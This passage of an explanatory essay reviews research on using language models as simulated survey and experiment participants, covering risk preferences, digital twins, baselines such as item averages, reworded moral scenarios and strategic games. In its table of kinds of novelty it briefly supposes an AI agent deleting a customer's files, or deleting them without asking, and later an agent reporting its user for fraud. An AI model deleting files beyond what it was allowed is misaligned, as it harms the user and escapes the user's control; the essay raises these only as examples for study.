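If r is zero, the person cares only about the average payoff. The larger r is, the more of that average they will give up to reduce risk.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in all four cities. The other model, o1-mini, was more risk-averse than people in three cities but less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong, although the paper's abstract describes both models as more risk-averse. Prompting in Chinese moved the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing further from the human values, even though most of the original data from those two cities was collected in Chinese.

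The Sydney figures imply very different choices. One gamble offered an equal chance of 0.5 or 20. It is worth about the same as a certain 7.3 to someone with the human average of 0.420, but only about 1.7 to someone with GPT-4o's average. If the alternative is a certain 4, as in one of the Sydney questions, the first person would gamble and the second would take the 4.

Researchers could easily miss this in an experiment. Suppose they raise the certain payment from 1 to 8 and measure how many people switch to it. Both the typical person and the typical simulated participant gamble when the payment is 1 and take the payment when it is 8, so the simulated effect has the right direction and size. But they choose differently at every amount between about 1.7 and 7.3. Song and colleagues warn that policymakers who relied on such simulations could adopt overly cautious policies.

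Neither GPT-4o nor o1-mini is current, and o1-mini was already closer to people in most cities. The models also had instructions to weigh expected income against risk, which may have influenced their choices. Some human samples were unusual too, such as Dhaka's, which consisted entirely of male taxi drivers.

### What a large set of effects would have to cover

Defenders of simulation can reply that nobody relies on a single effect, and a model that reproduces hundreds of effects does have far less room for hidden errors than one that reproduces only the effect of an apology. With the right set of effects, one could work out which reply people would choose. For example, removing the explanation from reply A and then adding the refund turns it into reply B. If a model predicts the effect of each change exactly, the two effects add up to people's real preference between the replies.

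A model can get the direction of every effect right and still choose the wrong reply. Suppose that removing the explanation lowers people's rating by 0.6 and adding the refund raises it by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. If the model estimates these effects at −0.9 and +0.7, its net effect is −0.2, and it chooses the reply that people rate lower. A model that doubled both effects would get +0.4 and still choose correctly. The error comes from misjudging the relative sizes of the effects, so a high correlation across many effects is better evidence about choices than a high success rate on direction.

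The effects would also have to cover every feature on which the options differ and the interactions between features, such as a refund that makes an apology unnecessary. Ten features form 45 pairs, and models have done worse on interactions. It may be easier to have some people compare the replies directly, then check the model against their answers.

Knowing more average effects tells us less about individuals than one might expect. Suppose five experiments each support a finding that holds for 80% of people. If the same people are the exceptions every time, all five findings hold for 80% of the population. If being an exception to one finding is unrelated to being an exception to the others, all five hold for about 33%. If a different fifth of the population is the exception to each finding, all five hold for nobody.

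Psychologists disagree about how seriously to take that last possibility. Heck (2021), in *Assessing the 'Paradox' of Converging Evidence by Modeling the Joint Distribution*, argued that it is too pessimistic, since a common trait often makes people respond consistently across experiments. Under his statistical model, some people always fit all the predictions. Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2022), in *A re-examination of the lower bounds on the 'paradox' of converging evidence*, replied that his conclusion depends on untestable assumptions. They added that under either approach, the share of people who fit every prediction shrinks quickly as the number of predictions grows, even when the effects are large and people are fairly consistent. Researchers have to ask the same people several of the questions to find out who the exceptions are.

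## Predicting the average person and predicting a particular person

Several datasets now record the same people's answers to many questions. Researchers have used them to build digital twins, which are simulated participants that each draw on one real person's earlier answers or interview. A digital twin is supposed to answer a new question as that person would. This is hard to check, because a model can score well on individuals even if it has only learned what people in general tend to say.

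### Three ways to match human answers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which simulated answers can match human ones. They can match the item average, which is the mean human answer to a question, the spread of human answers around that average, or each person's own answer. Matching each person's answer also requires predicting the individual deviation, which is how far that person's answer lies from the item average.

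Suppose five of the delivery firm's customers rate its apology from 0 to 100, and two forecasters try to predict the ratings.

| Customer | Real rating | Cautious forecaster | Lifelike forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dev | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Eva | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Both forecasters get the average of 60 right. The lifelike one also gets the spread right, because it gives the same five ratings as the customers, but it assigns most of them to the wrong people. A common measure of individual accuracy subtracts the average error from 100. On that measure, the lifelike forecaster scores 52, while the cautious one scores a respectable-looking 76 even though its forecasts don't distinguish Ana from Eva.

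Most published tests cannot show whether a model predicts a particular person's answers or only the average person's. Ahn and his co-authors classified 52 empirical papers that support using models in place of human respondents. Of these, 35 tested only averages or other group-level results, and 11 tested the spread or shape of the answers. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six checked whether the model did better than predicting the average answer to each question for everyone.

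### What 85% accuracy means

One of those six papers, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), produced the best-known figure in the field. The researchers built digital twins of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

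People's own consistency is a sensible standard, since nobody would expect a model to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. But the measure gives a twin credit for every correct answer, including those anyone could have guessed because most people give them. A revised version of the paper, with simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much this matters. The last column below divides each score by people's own consistency, 79.5%.

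| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

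Always giving the most common answer already scores 75%, so it makes more sense to measure progress from there. The interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds of it. Personal information therefore brings a substantial gain, but a much smaller one than readers might infer from the figures of 87% and 92%.

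A second dataset shows the same problem more starkly. For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other characteristics, then built a digital twin of each person. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%.

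### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances* (2026). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article, and compared the answers of 1,784 people with those of their twins.

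The twins, which were given each person's answers to more than 500 questions, had an average accuracy of 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.746 when it received only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 when it received no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. By this measure, those 500-plus answers added almost no accuracy beyond demographics.

The twins do somewhat better when judged by correlation. The researchers calculated it separately for each outcome, across participants, so knowing the item average doesn't help a forecaster. The mean correlation was 0.197 for the twins and 0.145 for the model given only demographics. Correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, predictions of 3 and 3 miss each answer by one point, and so do predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair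 puts the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak, perhaps partly because the answers are hard to predict from the available information. Peng and his co-authors trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data and other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins, which used no human answers to the new questions.

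The researchers identified five ways in which the twins distorted the people they represented:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the real people.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of the model that knew only demographics.
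- **Unequal accuracy.** The twins predicted people with more education and higher incomes better than others. They also did better on people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** The twins trusted other people more than the real participants did, accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- **Excessive rationality.** The twins knew facts that their human counterparts did not, and avoided some common errors of reasoning.

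The missing variety matters even when the goal isn't to predict individuals. If a company wants to know how many customers would hate a new policy, simulated answers that cluster near the average will understate the number. An AI system trained on such answers can also underrepresent how much people disagree.

### Dividing an answer into its parts

There are two possible explanations for weak predictions of individuals. The model may miss something lasting about each person, or the answers may be partly random, in which case nobody could predict them fully. Ahn and his co-authors separated these explanations using 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They treated each answer as a sum:

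answer = item average + general tendency + question-specific view + noise

Suppose the average rating of the apology is 60 and a customer named Dana gives it 85, an individual deviation of +25. Perhaps 5 of those points come from a habit of rating everything highly, 14 from a particular fondness for apologies, and 6 from a good mood that day. We can't work out this division from one answer, but if many people answer many questions more than once, we can estimate how large each part is across the whole group. The researchers did this with a statistical model, and the reasoning behind it has three steps.

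They first subtract the item average from every answer, which leaves the individual deviations. They then compare each person's deviations on the two occasions. If noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the other, the correlation between the two sets of deviations equals the stable share of their variation:

correlation = (G + Q) / (G + Q + N)

Here G, Q and N are the amounts of variation due to general tendencies, question-specific views and noise. The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variation in individual deviations persisted when the same people answered again, and 38.8% was noise. The share that persists is the retest ceiling. A predictor can't explain more than this, because the rest changes from one occasion to the next.

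The last step divides the stable part into a person's general tendency, which is their average stable deviation across all the questions, and their question-specific views, which are whatever remains. General tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the variation and question-specific views for 54.8%. About nine-tenths of the stable variation is therefore specific to particular questions, so knowing that Dana rates generously helps little in predicting which messages she likes.

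### How much the models explain

The same method of removing the item average can be applied to any dataset that pairs each model prediction with a real person's answer. Ahn and colleagues used four such datasets: Twin-2K-500, the studies by Peng's team, GPT-3's predictions for respondents to the 2016 election survey (from *Out of One, Many*), and predictions for a collection of social science experiments. The share explained in the table is the square of the correlation between predicted and real deviations.

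| Dataset | Individual deviations explained | Model's accuracy (0–100) | Item average's accuracy (0–100) | Spread of model's answers relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 | 63% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 | 58% |
| 2016 election survey | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 | 99% |
| Social science experiments | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 | 49% |

The item average was more accurate than the model in all four. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because calculating an item average requires the human answers that simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. But it shows that a model can score above 70 without using any information about the person.

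The models did use some of that information. When the researchers matched each person in Peng's studies with the predictions made for another participant, the share explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. The models had also learned a good deal about people in general. The model's average answers to 133 questions from those studies had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages.

In Twin-2K-500, the model's 5.3% is about a twelfth of the 61.2% ceiling, so noise doesn't explain most of what the model missed. The model recovered about a tenth of the variation in question-specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, and fell short of 100% only because those answers contained noise too. A company that already has a customer's answer from last month should therefore use it instead of asking a model. But digital twins are attractive mainly because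 they can answer questions the person has never been asked.

### Political views are easier to predict

The models did much better on political attitudes. Ten of the 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 asked whether people supported particular policies. On these, question-specific views accounted for 55.7% of the variation in individual deviations, and the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of it, or about a quarter. On another 29 questions, which had nothing to do with policy, question-specific views accounted for nearly as much of the variation (49.7%), but the model recovered only 0.4 points.

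The election survey shows a similar contrast. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variation in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but less than 0.1% in their patriotism. This is likely because political views tend to go together, so a model can use someone's party to predict much of their ideology. Party doesn't provide comparable information about whether that person would want an apology for a late parcel.

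The models may also fail to use some of the information they are given. Ahn and his co-authors fitted a simple regression to the same personal records, and it explained 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language model. But the regression had an important advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to each question.

Recent results from Park and colleagues suggest that twins can do considerably better when the personal information is close to the questions. The twins given the most information received a person's interview and their other answers to the General Social Survey. Interviews alone worked better for questions about work, religion and class, while survey answers worked better for attitudes. The interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another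 four in ten.

Using both sources reduced some of the distortions that Peng's team had found. The twins matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. Twins based only on demographics matched their person less often (61%) than they matched that model (75%). The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. Differences in accuracy by education and income also shrank, and were no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answered when asked again.

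None of this helped predict people's choices in five economic games played for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most detailed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The twins' choices were still too close to those that would earn the most money. People's accounts of their lives and values may not show how they behave when generosity costs them money.

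A better model probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between these results and those of Ahn's team, who tested older models. In Peng's new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation in individual deviations than the older GPT-4.1 did. Three of the researchers behind the more favourable study have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

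### Training models on individual answers

Another possible remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model on individual participants' answers from 170 experiments and kept another 40 for testing.

Ahn and colleagues ran two versions of this model. The version trained to reproduce people's answers explained 7.6% of the variation in individual deviations in the training experiments, but only 0.7% in the 40 new ones. The other version, trained to favour people's real answers over alternatives, explained 3.7% in the training experiments and 1.8% in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained about 1.8% in the new experiments. Both versions had therefore learned something about the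 people in the training experiments that did not help with the new ones.

Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variation it recovered in question-specific views fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. Its estimates of the item averages also got worse, with the typical error growing from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. Fine-tuning made the model more like the lifelike forecaster in the parcel example, whose ratings varied realistically but belonged to the wrong customers.

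Fine-tuning did work for Park's team, who trained an open-weight model on interviews, survey answers and other participants' responses to the questions they wanted to predict answers to. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it on demographics instead of the interviews and survey answers, it reached only 62.2%, so the gain depended on the personal information. But this approach requires many people to answer the question first. It could help a pollster fill in answers for people who skipped a question, but the result is not evidence that the model could predict answers to a question nobody has been asked.

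### Better than asking another person

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of models comes from choices between two options, which are closer to preference labels than survey ratings are. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans which life they would prefer for themselves from each pair of life stories. Each story described a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, and weighted the responses to resemble the adult population. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

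The paper reports correlations, but each story was about equally likely to be chosen, so they convert easily into rates of agreement.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 answering immediately | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person about four weeks apart | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This can happen even if the model has no information about the individual, so it doesn't show that the model understands people better than they understand each other.

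Suppose 70% of people prefer life A and 30% prefer life B. A model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick A, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, or if both pick B, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. They therefore agree only 58% of the time. The other person is a worse guide because they sometimes belong to the minority. If p is the majority's share, the model's advantage is

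p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive whenever there is a majority but not complete agreement.

The researchers recognise this, and their analysis suggests that following the majority explains the result. They assume that people sometimes answer at random, and estimate from the repeated choices that this happens about 30% of the time. With this noise removed, an average of 80% of people prefer one life in a pair and 20% the other. The observed split is 71% to 29%, almost the same as in the example. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% after reasoning. If it had always identified the majority's preference, its correlations with individual choices would have been 0.38 and 0.39, not far above the actual 0.33 and 0.36.

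Identifying the majority is still an achievement, because the model couldn't have copied the answers. A research assistant wrote the stories for the project, and the researchers ran the model before publishing any results. They also estimated how much people valued the rest of each story, such as the relationships and career it described, compared with income. When the model answered immediately, its valuations of the 28 basic stories accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations. This is better evidence about average preferences than a list of correctly predicted effect directions, because it concerns which option people prefer overall.

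GPT-5.4 matched people less closely on specific trade-offs. Relative to income, when it answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 32% less. These estimates are uncertain enough that the model's and people's true values could be equal. After reasoning, it overvalued the two by 126% and 75%, even though reasoning had made it better at predicting choices. A model can evidently get better at picking the life most people prefer while getting worse at weighing the reasons they prefer it.

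The study offers little support for predicting particular people's preferences, and the researchers say this is beyond what they can establish. In an average pair, one person in five truly prefers the less popular life, so a model that follows the majority perfectly is wrong about all of them. Under the researchers' assumptions, someone who always knew the majority's preference would match about 71% of individual choices, while someone who knew each person's true preference would match about 85%. Personal information could therefore help considerably. But when the researchers told the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, its predictions did not meaningfully improve. Adding the person's answers to eight questions on topics such as money, work and risk did not help either.

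## New wordings, new situations and the reasons behind a judgment

Most of the tests described so far used the kinds of questions researchers have long asked people. But a developer who replaces human raters with a model, or an official who wants to predict how people would react to a new policy, needs answers about cases nobody has asked about. These cases can be new in very different ways, and success with one kind may be weak evidence of success with another.

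### Five kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The people | Customers in another city rate the delivery firm's usual apology |
| The wording | "We are sorry for the delay" becomes "We are sorry you noticed the delay" |
| The study | The firm tests a discount code in the same way as it tested the apology |
| The situation | A software agent apologises for deleting a customer's files |
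| The question | Should the agent delete files without asking if it is almost certain the customer would agree? |

Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of change. Familiar features can take new values, as when people divide $5 instead of $20, or the features themselves can change, as when people pay into a common pool instead of dividing a sum with one partner.

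Models have their best record on new studies with a familiar design, since GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments that came out after its training data ended. But when people have no settled view on a question, they may form an opinion only while answering, so the wording or the preceding question can change their answer. There may then be no fixed answer for a model to match, and even a perfect forecast would predict only the result of one particular survey.

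Training an assistant to help with emails mostly involves new wordings and new examples of familiar things. The questions that matter most for safety more often involve new situations or unsettled issues, such as what an AI agent should do when it finds evidence that its user is committing fraud. Few people have faced that decision from either side, so there is little text about how people react to it. Even routine labelling can come to involve unfamiliar cases, because a model's outputs change during training.

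### When one word changes the meaning

Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. But the scenarios described familiar kinds of good and bad behaviour, so a model could match people's ratings by recognising the words usually used to describe them.

To test this, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of the scenarios for *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.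 The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors.

| Original | Rewording | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Tried to find a lost briefcase's owner | ... its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
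| Set traps to kill stray cats | ... rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

A forecaster could reach a correlation of 0.5 without noticing any of the changes in wording. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded ones, so repeating the original ratings would score 0.54. GPT-3.5 (0.46) and GPT-4o-mini (0.53) did no better than that, and Centaur (0.61) and Llama (0.64) did only slightly better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals.

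Some of the rewordings are absurd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth and interacting with aliens, and in another, somebody closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. Averaged over the scenarios, the typical distance of a rating from the mean rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. It could seem unfair to expect a model to match people on questions that people find confusing.

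The objection explains only part of the result. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so the human averages are accurate to within about 0.3 points even when opinions differ widely. The rewording changed the sign of people's average rating in eight of the 30 scenarios, but never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's. Six of those eight rewordings, including all four in the table, describe things that could easily happen. GPT-4o-mini also often gave extreme ratings where people were divided. People's average for somebody who shields their money from falling debris with their own body was exactly 0, while GPT-4o-mini's was 3.85.

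A more serious limitation is that all four models are old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. But they also acknowledge that larger models confuse words with their opposites less often, and Llama and Centaur already responded more to the rewordings than the GPT models did. A current model would probably distinguish "wrongfully" from "rightfully". The study is therefore weak evidence about how well today's models would do, but it does show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases and still fail on slightly altered ones.

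A model's answers can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* describes work by Lutz and colleagues in which some models approximated the spread of human answers with careful prompts, but minor changes to the prompt's format changed the results dramatically.

### A simple game that models played badly

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which players have to anticipate each other. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 guarantees the most money, but someone who expects the other player to do so should ask for 19. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down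 suggests that the player is thinking one step further ahead.

The table shows what people did when Arad and Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012. In a variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The last column gives the equilibrium, the mix of choices at which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is the same in both versions.

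| Amount requested | People, basic game | People, variant | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| 19 | 12% | 47% | 10% |
| 18 | 30% | 22% | 15% |
| 17 | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| 16 | 6% | 4% | 25% |
| 15 | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| 11–14 | 13% | 3% | 0% |

People don't follow the equilibrium, and their most common choice moves from 17 to 19 under a variant of the rules that leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each. The advanced models mostly answered 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers were spread across the whole range. The variant didn't change the answers of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced of the eight. The language of the prompt did change some models' answers, even though the rules were the same.

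In earlier studies, models had done well in the beauty contest, a better-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that models could recite the instructions for the well-known games but not for the 11–20 game, which suggests that memory contributed to the earlier success. Giving the models examples of human choices helped only a little. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human results reproduced the human pattern, and the researchers believe it merely copied the data. Centaur did not reproduce the pattern, even though it had been trained on human experiments.

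### Agents that predicted new games

Manning and Horton started from the same game and got much better results. Their work is the best evidence so far that simulated participants can predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They agree with Gao and colleagues that an unaided model is a poor predictor of how people play this game, because GPT-4o without special instructions asked for 19 shekels in 87% of their runs. Their method for improving the predictions has three steps.

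The researchers first wrote ten prompts, most of them based on the theory that people differ in how far ahead they think. One reads "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They then looked for the mixture of prompts whose combined answers best matched the choices of the 108 people who had played the basic game. In the best mixture, 47% of the agents get the prompt quoted above, 34% get one covering zero to five steps of thinking, and 11% get one for picking lower numbers at random. Finally, they tested this mixture, unchanged, on two variants of the game that other people had played. Compared with the unaided model, it reduced the mismatch with human choices by 71% in one variant and 84% in the other.

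The human data from the basic game, which Manning and Horton call a seed game, set only the proportions of the mixture. They did not show how people would play under other rules, so GPT-4o had to work out what someone who thinks two steps ahead would do in each new game. Human data alone were not enough to predict play in the variants. Manning and Horton also built agents that each always picked the same number, in proportions that exactly matched the 108 people's choices. These agents fitted the seed game perfectly but did worse than the unaided model on both variants. Another set of agents played historical figures, and their best mixture, which was 89% Julius Caesar, hardly fitted even the seed game.

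The main test used a much larger set of games. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games, some rewarding cooperation and others competition, by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the conditions for winning it and other features. They drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each one, which left 4,249 usable choices. They had built the agents months earlier. The table shows how much more probability, on (geometric) average, the agents assigned to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

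| Alternative | Advantage of the agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 times |

The cognitive hierarchy model is a well-regarded theory in which players reason to different depths and each responds to the mix of players who reason less deeply. The agents outperformed it in 64% of the games. But the last row of the table suggests that these baselines were weak. Treating every option as equally likely requires no knowledge of people, yet by this measure it did better than the unaided model and both theories. The cognitive hierarchy model was also at a disadvantage because nobody had data from these games to set its one adjustable number, so Manning and Horton used a typical value from older studies.

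Still, the option the agents rated most likely was the one people chose 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess. In a smaller experiment with four new games, the agents predicted 955 new participants' choices in two of the games better than Arad and Rubinstein's human results from near-identical games did. So a simulation can sometimes predict people's choices better than real data from other people.

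Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random, their results also apply to the hundreds of thousands of games that nobody played. They don't extend to situations outside that set of 883,320 games, all of which ask two players to pick a number for points. The method also needs a good theory of what drives people's choices, along with human data from related situations. Economists had decades of both for strategic games, but there is no comparable theory of how people judge an AI agent that reports its user for fraud. Some of the improvement may also have come from having the agents reason in writing before they chose, which the unaided model apparently did not do.

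### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may reach the same verdicts as people by responding to different features of a case, which is one reason it can fail in new situations. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for most cases, choose reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as most of the human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases.

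Annotators' and models' reasons differed most in cases where somebody makes an excuse. In one, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other moral principle in these cases, and models cited it much less.

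A model that agrees with a person on test cases may disagree on new ones if the two judge by different features. Suppose a person rejects every irrelevant excuse, and a model rejects every excuse that mentions wrongdoing. Of 100 test excuses, 45 are irrelevant and mention wrongdoing, 45 have neither feature, and 10 have only one. The person and the model agree on 90 of them. In a new set, half the excuses are irrelevant and half mention wrongdoing, but the two features are unrelated. Agreement then falls to 50%. For example, the model would accept "No, because it's my birthday", which the person would reject. The developer could not predict the size of this drop from the first set, however much testing they did on it.

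Machidon and colleagues did not test whether agreement falls in this way. Also, the reasons people or models give may not have determined their verdicts. People disagree about reasons too. In everyday moral cases, the principles two annotators selected had an overlap of 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, compared with 0.35 for an annotator and a model. There were only five annotators, all with similar Central European backgrounds.

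*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar mismatch with many more people, using existing data from two German samples of 125 and 742. Participants read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants and five models rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how the average ratings differed between reporting and silence, using the smaller human sample.

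| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

All five models reproduced the direction of the effect on character, which is what a typical replication would check. But people did not think a doctor who reported the fraud was more eager to help others than one who stayed silent, and they were more likely to suspect the reporting doctor of hostility. Every model rated the reporting doctor as more eager to help, and the increase in perceived hostility was smaller in every model than in people.

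This could lead to wrong predictions about a doctor who reports a rival just before a promotion. People who saw more hostility also gave lower character ratings, and this link was weaker or absent in four of the five models. The error might be modest, however, because people's character ratings were only about 0.14 points lower for each extra point of perceived hostility. Even a three-point difference corresponds to about 0.4 points. Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis and studied only one scenario.

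### When the circumstances change

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested more directly whether agreement on a basic case carries over to altered versions of it. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and changed one circumstance at a time. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with family.

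Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. This is some evidence against the idea that models overlook small but meaningful changes. In a survey of 132 people, all three changes shifted human judgments in the same direction. But people responded most to family (12 points), then to suffering (11) and benefits (8), while most models responded most to benefits.

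A model's agreement with people on the basic dilemmas poorly predicted whether its judgments would shift in the same scenarios as theirs. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the basic dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 when the benefits changed and 0.61 when the suffering changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, and its correlations were 0.40 and 0.20.

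These correlations are very uncertain. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, and each person saw one version of each. If people were split evenly among the four versions, about 33 judged each one. Chance would then typically shift the difference between two versions by about 12 percentage points, as much as the largest average effect. Some of the apparent mismatch between models and people is therefore probably noise in the human data. A larger survey could show that agreement on basic cases is a better guide than it seems here.

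### Which measurements carry over

Some measurements of a model predict its behaviour in other situations. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) measured appetite for risk in 547 people and 54 models, 29 of which were competent and consistent enough to include in the main analysis. They used three measures: survey questions about how likely the respondent was to do things like take a skydiving class, lottery questions that offered a choice between a gamble and a certain payment, and real dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

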